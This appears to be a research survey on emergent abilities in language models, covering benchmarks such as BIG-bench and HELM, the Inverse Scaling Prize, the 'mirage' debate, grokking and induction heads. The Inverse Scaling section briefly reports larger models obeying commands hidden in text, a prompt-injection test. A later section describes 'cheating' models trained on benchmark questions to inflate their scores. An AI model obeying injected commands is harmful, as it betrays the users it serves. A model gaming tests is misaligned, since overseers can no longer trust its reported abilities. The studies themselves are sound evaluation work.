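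The point of comparison was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending within two years from 137 facts about the person, not including race. The news organisation ProPublica had collected COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, along with records of whether they reoffended, and had found the scores inaccurate and racially biased. In a later study, people with little or no experience of criminal justice made predictions from a short description of each defendant, and their predictions were similarly inaccurate and biased.

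Ganguli and colleagues gave language models the same short descriptions of defendants, listing each person's sex, age, current charge and criminal record. One version also stated the person's race. Each prompt began with 50 randomly chosen example cases with answers and ended by asking whether this person would commit another crime within two years. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "Yes" and "No".

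They measured accuracy and also the false-positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the predictor had expected to:

false-positive rate = people wrongly expected to reoffend / all people who did not reoffend

The rate for Black defendants divided by the rate for white defendants would be 1 if this kind of mistake were equally common in both groups.

| Predictor | Accuracy | False-positive ratio, Black to white |
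|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race not stated | 63% | 1.5 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race stated | 63% | 2.21 |

Accuracy rose with model size, and the false-positive ratio also rose once models reached about 12 billion parameters. Stating the defendant's race did not significantly change accuracy but made the ratio worse. The researchers suspect that the bias came from both the solved cases and the pretraining text.

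The largest model had a higher ratio than COMPAS but raised fewer false alarms. When the prompt stated race, the model wrongly predicted that 30% of Black defendants and 12.6% of white defendants would reoffend, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (Dividing 30 by 12.6 gives about 2.4, which differs slightly from the paper's ratio of 2.21.) Because the model was slightly less accurate than COMPAS despite raising fewer false alarms, it probably missed more of the people who did reoffend.

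Ganguli and colleagues caution that no single predictor can satisfy all of the many measures of fairness at once. On another measure, which compares accuracy between the two groups, they found no clear trend with model size. They also note that the data contain errors and biases, so scores on them are weak evidence of how a tool would work in court.

The experiment is better evidence that inputs are open-ended than that abilities jump suddenly, since accuracy rose gradually. The ability is also modest. A coin toss would be right half the time, and untrained people given a few facts do about as well as COMPAS. But it took only a prompt to turn the model into a biased predictor of crime, and a company that tested only its planned uses would have had no reason to try this one.

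### Why companies build what they cannot predict

Scaling laws let a developer estimate the loss a model will reach on a given budget before spending it. If a valuable skill improves as the loss falls, the developer can estimate the financial return as well. Ganguli and colleagues argue that this "de-risks" large models, making them less like speculative research and more like ordinary engineering. Scaling laws also help during development. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, engineers know to look for a bug. They can also check whether a new technique improves the model more than making it larger would.

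The paper tests this reasoning on film recommendations. The researchers told language models a person's age, gender, occupation and past ratings, and had them predict that person's rating of another film on a scale from 1 to 5. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had reached 0.82. If the trend continued, a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, more than 4,000 times the size of GPT-3, which was a good reason not to spend the money on building one for this task.

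A company can expect to profit from broad average improvement without knowing which tasks will improve, and scientific interest and prestige add to the pressure to build. The profit calculation leaves out unknown abilities, and the company may discover a harmful one only after release. In a memo for policymakers about the paper, Anthropic wrote that developers "can't tell you precisely what new behaviors will emerge" as they scale up. Bowman compared this to buying a mystery box, and adds that laboratories also cannot say with much confidence what preparations a responsible release will need.

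As evidence, Ganguli and colleagues list nine models of roughly GPT-3's size or larger that other organisations announced by early 2022, in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel. The list fits their argument but doesn't prove it. These organisations may have copied GPT-3 just because it worked, and the paper has no direct evidence of how they decided. The argument also relies on a link between loss and useful performance that Ganguli and colleagues call loose.

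Developers can predict some harms by studying smaller models. Toxicity rose smoothly with model size, so a company could have anticipated it and planned for it. The argument applies best to harmful abilities that smaller models lack or that nobody has thought to test, because a company can forecast a larger model's benefits but not these harms.

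## Collaborative benchmarks built to map unknown abilities

When Ganguli and colleagues called for a systematic study of sudden jumps in early 2022, a much larger group had already been working on one for a year. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), Ethan Dyer and others at Google Research predicted in 2020 that language models would have transformative effects, but did not know what they would be. So they asked other researchers for difficult and varied tasks to test the models on.

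The staff of one laboratory mostly test for abilities they already have in mind. OpenAI knew that GPT-3 could program, but learned from a user that it could make websites. Hundreds of people with different specialities will probably think of more things to try. The name of the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench) refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to answer questions as convincingly as a person would.

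### How BIG-bench worked

Google created the project's public page on the code-sharing site GitHub on 15 January 2021, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Contributors submitted tasks there, each with questions and a scoring rule, and other researchers reviewed the tasks. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that the organisers used ten criteria to choose tasks. The resulting paper, published in June 2022, eventually listed 450 authors from 132 institutions and covered 204 tasks. Synced (2022) reported that the team considered the benchmark "living" and would keep accepting tasks.

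The organisers ran the tasks on Google's own models and on GPT-3, and also had human raters attempt them. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors, reports that scores rose with model size but remained low, both in absolute terms and compared with the raters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on dozens of tasks.

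Larger models also tended to show more social bias when the context was ambiguous. For example, a model might assign a higher probability to "will grow up to be a good doctor" as the ending of a sentence about a boy than of one about a girl. Bias could decrease with size when the context was less ambiguous, and the right prompt could reduce it.

Models improved smoothly with size on most tasks, did not improve at all on some, and showed what the organisers called breakthroughs on about 5%. This comes closer to answering Ganguli and colleagues' question about how often jumps happen than three hand-picked examples do. But the organisers said they were especially interested in sudden new abilities, which may have attracted tasks of that kind. The 5% applies only to this collection of tasks, not to everything a model might do.

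### Linearity and breakthroughness

To sort the tasks, the organisers defined one measure of steady improvement, "linearity", and one of sudden improvement, "breakthroughness". Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, set out the formulas. If models of increasing size score y₁, y₂, …, yₙ on a task, the overall change is

I = ±(highest score − lowest score)

The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the one with the lowest. Both measures divide this by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models:

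linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

One very large step greatly increases the mean but may not change the median, so a curve that stays flat and then jumps has low linearity and high breakthroughness.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, which are not from BIG-bench, illustrate the calculation. The four largest models scored 0.75%, 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4%, so I is 79.65 and the steps are 0.15, 7.5 and 72. The squared steps are about 0.02, 56.25 and 5,184. Dividing I by the square root of their mean (√1,747 ≈ 41.8) gives a linearity of 1.9. Dividing I by the square root of their median (√56.25 = 7.5) gives a breakthroughness of 10.6. Three equal steps would give 3 on both measures.

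| GPT-3 task | Steps between models, in percentage points | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 0.15, 7.5, 72 | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| Rotated word | 5.2, 5.8, 10.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Reversed word | 0.06, 0.12, 0.02 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The measures correctly show addition as the sudden case. But they describe only the shape of a curve, so reversed words score almost as high on linearity as rotated words, even though the largest model got only 0.44% of the reversed words right in this test. Breakthroughness also depends heavily on which models the developer trained. Without the 6.7-billion-parameter model, addition's breakthroughness would drop from 10.6 to 1.6.

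The size at which a jump occurs varies too. On BIG-bench's own arithmetic task, GPT-3 rose above near-zero scores at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so at 68 billion. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that accuracy on 74 BIG-bench tasks followed how well a model predicted text, whatever its size. On six tasks that the paper classed as breakthroughs, accuracy climbed steeply once the loss fell below about 2.1. (Whether such jumps are real or come from the scoring rule became a dispute of its own, which Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) describes.)

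### Films, proverbs and shapes

In one of the oddest tasks, models had to name the film that a row of emojis described. The simplest models produced nonsense about "a man who is a man who is a man". Medium-sized ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. People post puzzles like this online, so the training data may have included similar ones, but a company would be unlikely to put the task on a list of abilities to check before release.

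When Dyer and colleagues offered a choice of answers instead of asking for the film's title, accuracy rose more gradually with model size. Some smaller models could evidently connect emojis with films but could not produce the exact title. The wording of questions also affected scores on other tasks, as it had with GPT-3's translations, so a BIG-bench score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

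Another task was to supply an English proverb similar in meaning to one in Kiswahili. This task and one on identifying offensive passages in mixed Hindi and English were both among the breakthroughs. Few English-speaking teams would have thought of either, which supports the case for an open call.

High scores could also mislead. In the geometric shapes task, the model reads a list of drawing commands and names the shape they would produce. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) noticed in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that whenever the list had exactly three line-drawing commands, the answer was a triangle. A model could identify triangles by counting these commands, without working out where the lines went.

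Human scores also need careful interpretation, because a model could beat the average rater without mastering the task. On a multiple-choice task about interpreting emojis as symbols, the models stayed near the 20% expected from guessing. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* reports that the human raters averaged only 36%, although the best got everything right.

### BIG-Bench Hard and the effect of a better prompt

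A larger model can do better on a test where a smaller model's failure seemed to come from its design. OpenAI found that GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be how the model was built or trained, and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which was larger but had the same general design, later scored above chance.

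Mirac Suzgun and colleagues investigated such failures in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022). According to systems-analysis.ru's *Big-Bench Hard*, they selected 23 tasks on which no model in the original study had beaten the average human rater. They wanted to know whether the tasks were beyond the models or whether poor prompting partly caused the failures.

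The original prompts called for answers without any working. With solved examples that showed the steps, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, beat it on 17. Some of the change came from using newer models, since both beat the average rater on a few tasks even without steps. The rest came from abilities that the models already had but the original prompts had not brought out. BIG-bench contained an enormous variety of questions but presented them in much the same way, so its breadth did little to reveal abilities that needed a different prompt.

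### HELM's grid

A collection of volunteers' proposals does not come with a list of what is missing. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tried to supply one in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They developed their benchmark, HELM, at Stanford University by first classifying possible uses and the qualities people want in each, then choosing which combinations to test.

HELM's core is a grid of 16 scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news, and seven kinds of measure: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The researchers filled 98 of the grid's 112 cells. They also listed gaps outside the grid, including neglected dialects of English and measures of trustworthiness. They used another 26 scenarios to examine particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and disinformation.

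Before HELM, developers chose their own tests, and two major models had no tests in common in their original papers. The average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios. HELM raised this to 96% by testing 30 models under the same conditions. The testing cost $38,001 in fees and used about 19,500 hours of processor time.

Measuring several qualities exposed weaknesses that accuracy alone would have hidden. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia fell from 72.6% to 38.9% accuracy on questions about stories when the researchers altered the text, for example by adding typos. A 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, ranked among the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness, though it was about a tenth the size of the Microsoft and Nvidia model.

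To keep the comparison fair, Liang and colleagues gave every model five solved examples in a simple, generic prompt. They acknowledge that step-by-step prompts would probably have produced better results, and that changing the details of a prompt can move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. HELM is therefore good for comparing models under ordinary use, but less useful for finding the most any of them can do. The grid also shows gaps only in uses its designers had already thought of.

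### Paying for tasks that larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize invited the public to submit only tasks on which models get worse as they get larger (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). It offered up to $250,000 in total, with one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each. Entrants developed their tasks on GPT-3, and the organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the pattern was not specific to GPT-3.

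The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned. They awarded no second or grand prizes because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure it demonstrated would matter in the real world. People found the winning tasks easy, agreeing with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

One winning task, Memo Trap, asks for a quotation ending in the word "heavy" and begins it with "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models know the saying better, so they are more likely to finish with "fonder" instead of following the instruction. Another winner redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit.

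Some of these trends soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on those four.

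Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, though they did not test this explanation. In one contest entry, the model must choose what a beagle is not, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". On this account, a small model picks at random. A medium-sized model links beagles to dogs but fails to process the "not", so it does worse than chance. A larger model processes the "not" and answers correctly. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model still scored lower than the smallest.

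GPT-4 gave similarly mixed results in 2023:

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not by how it turned out | 100% |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument that John has no pet | Nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the new fact that would help explain an event | Good |
| Memo Trap | End a familiar saying with a different word | Worse than chance and than every GPT-3 model |

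The results for Modus Tollens are less striking than they look because the correct answer to every question was "Yes". A small model that always favoured "Yes" would have scored 100% without using logic, and a larger one that always favoured "No" would have scored zero.

Some trends also reversed for the worse. In the Prompt Injection task, the model must repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying commands hidden in them. Models first improved with size as they learned to copy the text, then got worse as they began following the hidden commands. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to be safer.

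Several of the winning tasks measured tendencies more than abilities. A model that writes "fonder" can presumably write "heavy" instead, and PaLM's improvement after one solved example suggests that it often needed only a clearer indication of the task.

### Harder tests for better models

By early 2025, the best models scored over 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped including it in their reports. Much of this was because models had improved, but the benchmark also had weaknesses. Eight of its 23 tasks offered only two possible answers, and another five tasks offered at most five answers.

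Kazemi and colleagues at Google replaced every task with a harder one of a similar kind. They tried each new task on two Google models and revised it until both scored below 70%. In an early attempt, they only made logical expressions longer, but a model kept solving them by writing a line of code. They had to change the task so that this no longer worked.

On the finished benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which heavily penalise a low score on any one task. A model with 80% on one task and 5% on another would have an ordinary average of 42.5% but a harmonic mean of only 9.4%. The models date from early 2025 and are now several generations old, so their scores are a baseline for the benchmark and don't show the limits of AI systems in late 2026. The scores were also low partly because of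 how the researchers had chosen the tasks.

Humanity's Last Exam, also from 2025, used a similar filter. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected difficult questions from academic experts and kept those that leading models got wrong. Filtering like this keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it steers contributors towards known weaknesses. BIG-bench's original invitation was better suited to finding strengths nobody had suspected.

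Other projects also accept tasks from anyone but cover a narrower subject. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents that type commands into a computer. Its *Contributing* page offers co-authorship to anyone who earns six points, with two points for each accepted task. LegalBench invites tasks in legal reasoning and, according to Hazy Research's *Contributing to LegalBench*, checks that each is legally correct. Specialists can write more realistic tests than those in a general benchmark, but only of abilities that people in their field already care about.

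### Does a score measure an ability?

Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders check the results, but it also makes the questions available as training data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment with "cheating" models, which were deliberately trained on the test questions from all ten parts of a smaller version of HELM. Developers can do the same by accident when they gather text from the web. A model that has memorised the answers may get a high score, which can lead developers to believe it has skills it lacks.

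In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis posted online in February 2026, Kearns (2025) asks whether benchmark scores measure abilities at all. Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Kearns points to leaked questions, wrong answer keys, and studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem greatly altered scores.

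One remedy is to combine many imperfect tests. If a model does well on several kinds of reasoning problem, researchers can look for a common ability behind the scores using factor analysis, a statistical method psychologists use on human test results. With language models, however, the strongest common factor mostly reflects the model's size. Similarly, among schoolchildren of different ages, reading scores and shoe sizes would rise together only because both increase with age.

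Kearns therefore builds a two-stage statistical model. An AI model's size influences a set of underlying abilities, and these abilities, plus measurement error, produce its scores. When fitted to BIG-Bench Hard results from a public leaderboard, the statistical model described the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit better than a rival method based on scaling laws. So the scores contain information about abilities that size alone does not provide, but a single benchmark result is a poor way to extract it. The approach can find only abilities that affect scores on the tasks in the data.

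### What nobody thought to ask

BIG-bench's 204 tasks partly overlapped in what they measured. For *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models and trained a small network on some of them to predict the rest. Its typical error was less than 5 percentage points. It also did well on a modified arithmetic task known for sudden jumps in performance, probably because its training data included the same jump in other models or with other numbers of examples in the prompt. They also found a set of tasks a third the size of BIG-Bench Hard that was equally informative about a new family of models.

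Many tasks therefore repeat what others already show, but a small set of tests could still miss some of what a model can do. The network predicted less accurately when it had seen no results for a given combination of model family and task. Ye and colleagues had also removed the tasks on which every model scored zero, where a later model would be most likely to show something new.

Wei, Tay and colleagues acknowledge that researchers probably do not know all the tasks that models can already perform from a prompt. After ChatGPT's release, Quanta Magazine reported that an engineer at DeepMind had got it to imitate a computer running Linux, then had this imaginary computer run a program that calculated the first ten prime numbers. In the same article, Ganguli says that to study emergence "you have to have a case in mind". He and his colleagues at Anthropic were spending much of their time chatting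 with their models.

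## Are the sudden jumps real?

Models showed breakthroughs on about 5% of BIG-bench's tasks, and researchers disagree about what happened in those cases. Some think the larger models gained abilities that the smaller ones lacked. Others think the models were improving steadily, but the scoring rules hid this until the scores shot up. The answer affects how much warning developers can hope to get.

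### Abilities seen only in larger models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against model size, the line stays near chance up to some size, then rises well above chance. Extending the flat part of the line would therefore predict scores that are too low for the larger models. The paper collects examples from earlier studies and lists the scale at which each ability appeared; the table shows some of them.

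| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems with step-by-step prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
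| Exam questions in 30 subjects (MMLU) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The size at which an ability appears can vary with the method and the model. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers directly. Writing out the steps began to help LaMDA add even longer numbers at 40 million parameters, with about 3,500 times less training compute than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues also found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters but larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data.

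The last row is the case where OpenAI blamed GPT-3's failure on its design. Chinchilla failed too, so the explanation looked plausible. GPT-3 uses only the text before each word, and OpenAI proposed a model that reads text in both directions instead. PaLM then succeeded without that change. Its score jumped between the 62-billion-parameter model, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter model, which used about eight times as much. This is weak evidence of a sudden change, because nobody knows what a PaLM model halfway between those sizes would have scored.

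### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, of Stanford University, offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting a token right then rises smoothly too. If the test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, the score is roughly

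accuracy ≈ pᴸ

This is the formula for a chain of reasoning steps, applied to the tokens of an answer. An alternative measure is edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly L(1 − p), so it changes in proportion to p. For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
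|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

The first two columns improve steadily, while the third starts near zero and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates this contrast. A model with p = 0.2 would get a whole answer right about once in 3,000 questions, so it would probably score zero on a 1,000-question test and appear unable to do the task at all.

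Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. First, they had four GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size, but edit distance improved smoothly on the same outputs. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, although the formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which they admit is false.

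Next, they looked at which BIG-bench scoring rules produced jumps. More than 92% of the jumps in a list that Wei had compiled by hand came from just two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. This figure would mean less if most tasks used those two rules anyway, but BIG-bench often scored the same task in several ways, and the other rules rarely showed a jump. They also warn that with some 220 tasks, 40 rules and 10 families of models, a few curves would look sudden by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but multiplying the three figures gives about 90,000.)

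For the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks learned to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then counted only the photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off, and the count rose sharply at a certain network size. Another set got steadily better at naming handwritten characters, but appeared to gain the skill suddenly when the score required a whole series of characters to be right.

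These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every jump. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### The case of multiple-choice tests

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. They agreed that exact matching can hide small improvements that add up, and found that on six BIG-bench tasks the loss was already improving while scores were still near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete at best, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer that a small error could spoil.

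Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a sharp threshold, since a model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 10% to 49% changes nothing, while raising it from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one. This explains a sudden jump only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. Otherwise, the total score would rise gradually.

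They also rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gave and the correct ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). A lower score is better. LaMDA's jumps disappeared on this measure.

However, a model's Brier score can improve without any gain in skill, as Du, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Suppose a test has four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, which averages 1.5. A model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores twice as well, even though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues think that only the largest LaMDA model beat this kind of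 blind guessing on the four tasks in Schaeffer's graphs, but this isn't settled because they had to guess how Schaeffer had scaled the figures.

Their own experiments are stronger evidence. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. During the three largest runs, they tested a saved copy of the model about every 43 billion tokens. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so scores depended on how well a model predicted text rather than on its size.

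Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two exams using the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer, both of which change continuously. The threshold remained, but performance improved gradually past it, so the change was more a bend in the curve than a jump. Extending the flat part of the curve would still give a misleading prediction of performance past the threshold.

They suspect that these four benchmarks are harder than the others. Zhao and colleagues attribute jumps on MMLU to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the content of 57 subjects. This cannot explain the jump on GSM8K, which is not multiple-choice. The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

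### Further evidence on both sides

In their 2025 review, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci criticize Schaeffer's paper because they doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one edit away but off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to edit distance as a measure of skill, but the steady improvement in individual digits is still real and could have warned a developer.

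They also object to the cut-off for counting a BIG-bench result as emergent, which they report as a breakthroughness above 100. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would give only 8.5. GPT-3's three-digit addition, with a breakthroughness of 10.6 across its four largest models, would also fall short. Such a strict cut-off makes it less impressive that most scoring rules showed no jumps.

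Berti and colleagues cite French-to-English translation as an ability that jumps even under a continuous measure, BLEU. This example is weak because BLEU is itself a sharp measure, as Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix. It depends on matching runs of several words, so it can fall steeply when a model makes slightly more errors.

A better example in the survey is work by Gu and others (2025), who trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the text, the models memorised almost none of them, even after thousands of exposures to each fact. The researchers found a similar threshold in model size. Both thresholds appeared in the loss, so they were not produced by a scoring rule.

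As evidence against sudden jumps, the survey describes a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. But the models came from many developers who used different data and methods. If each model family had its own threshold at a different size, pooling the families would blur those thresholds into a gradual trend.

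### Is it all learning from examples?

Berti and colleagues summarise a different explanation from Lu and others (2023), who thought that most emergent abilities were in-context learning, the skill of picking up a task from solved examples in the prompt. Lu and others tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did little better than chance on all but two, one that relied on memory and one on grammar. Lu and others concluded that fine-tuning models to follow instructions improves their performance but does not give them genuine reasoning.

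Lu's conclusion was doubtful even for models of that period, because Kojima and colleagues had already got an instruction-tuned GPT-3 to solve most MultiArith problems without examples. Lu's experiments are also badly out of date. Berti and colleagues observe that later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 96% on GSM8K, and even those models are now several generations old. Even if in-context learning explained the other abilities, its own appearance would still need explaining, because pretraining does not directly reward it either.

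### Sudden learning in networks small enough to understand

In small networks, researchers can sometimes see what changes inside during a jump. Power, Burda and colleagues described one kind of jump in *Grokking* (2022). They trained networks on small sets of examples that followed an exact mathematical rule. A network first memorised its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. If training continued long past that point, its accuracy on new examples could rise to 100%.

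Neel Nanda and others worked out how this happens in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their networks learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, so that on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle. On the clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network combines the angles using identities such as

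cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Once they knew the method, the researchers could measure how much of it the network had built at each point in training. The network had been building it steadily before its results on new sums improved. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, the memorised answers at first outweighed the general method, and the sharp improvement came as the network got rid of them.

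The jump was real, and gradual progress led up to it, but the researchers could measure that progress only because they had already worked out the network's method, which can take years. Networks also grok clock multiplication, but their method looked hopelessly complicated until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it with a different mathematical tool and found that the networks were using a kind of logarithm to turn multiplication into addition.

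Grokking also depends on the set-up. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark made networks grok tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated grokking on the kind of mathematical data where others had found it. They trace the delay to a mismatch between how the training loss and the test loss depend on the overall size of a network's parameters. Du and colleagues hypothesize that a large model might grok particular patterns, such as addition, while it is still learning the rest of its text. But grokking appears after many passes through a small set of examples, whereas a language model is trained on most of its documents only once.

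A second kind of sudden learning does occur in language models, when they develop induction heads. These are a type of attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Colin Marsh" appears in a story and "Colin" appears again later, an induction head makes "Marsh" more likely to be predicted next. This is a simple form of in-context learning.

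*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form abruptly early in training, and that models get better at in-context learning at the same time. Unlike learning to add, this change is large enough to make a visible bump in the overall loss. Models with only one layer never show the bump.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies a network trained to label items using two labelled examples. The network first guessed at random between the two labels. Then its loss suddenly dropped to almost zero and its accuracy reached 99.99%, just as the induction heads formed. When the researchers blocked the first layer's heads from acting directly on the output, accuracy fell by only 0.01 points, so the later heads were producing the answers.

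Loss is a continuous measure, so no scoring rule could have produced these changes. But they happen during the training of a single model, while Wei's definition compares finished models of different sizes. The two kinds of change are connected when a network must reach a minimum size to learn something at all, as with the one-layer models.

### Many small jumps can make a smooth curve

If networks learn some skills all at once, the overall loss might be expected to fall in steps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud and others, proposes a reason why it does not. Suppose that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most often used ones first. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a model with the first n skills has a remaining loss of roughly

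loss from missing skills ∝ 1/n^α

The loss follows a smooth scaling law, although the model learns each skill in a jump. With α = 1, for example, learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. Scores would jump on a test of one skill but improve gradually on a test that draws on many.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that repeating the same documents does not supply rare skills that the documents lack, so a larger model gains less when developers have no new text to train it on.

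Michaud and others demonstrated the idea on an artificial dataset and found some support for it in language models, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and others later split a language model's loss by groups of similar examples and found breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden.

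### Luck in training

Developers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. Each run starts from random parameter values and uses the training data in random order. Zhao and colleagues studied how much this randomness matters by training 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then testing them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of networks that succeeded grew gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The researchers could get either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line from the same task by choosing different random starts.

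For example, suppose successful training runs score 90% and failed ones score zero, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score would rise evenly from 18% to 72%. But a developer with one model of each size would see only scores of zero or 90%, and could easily mistake a lucky run for a threshold.

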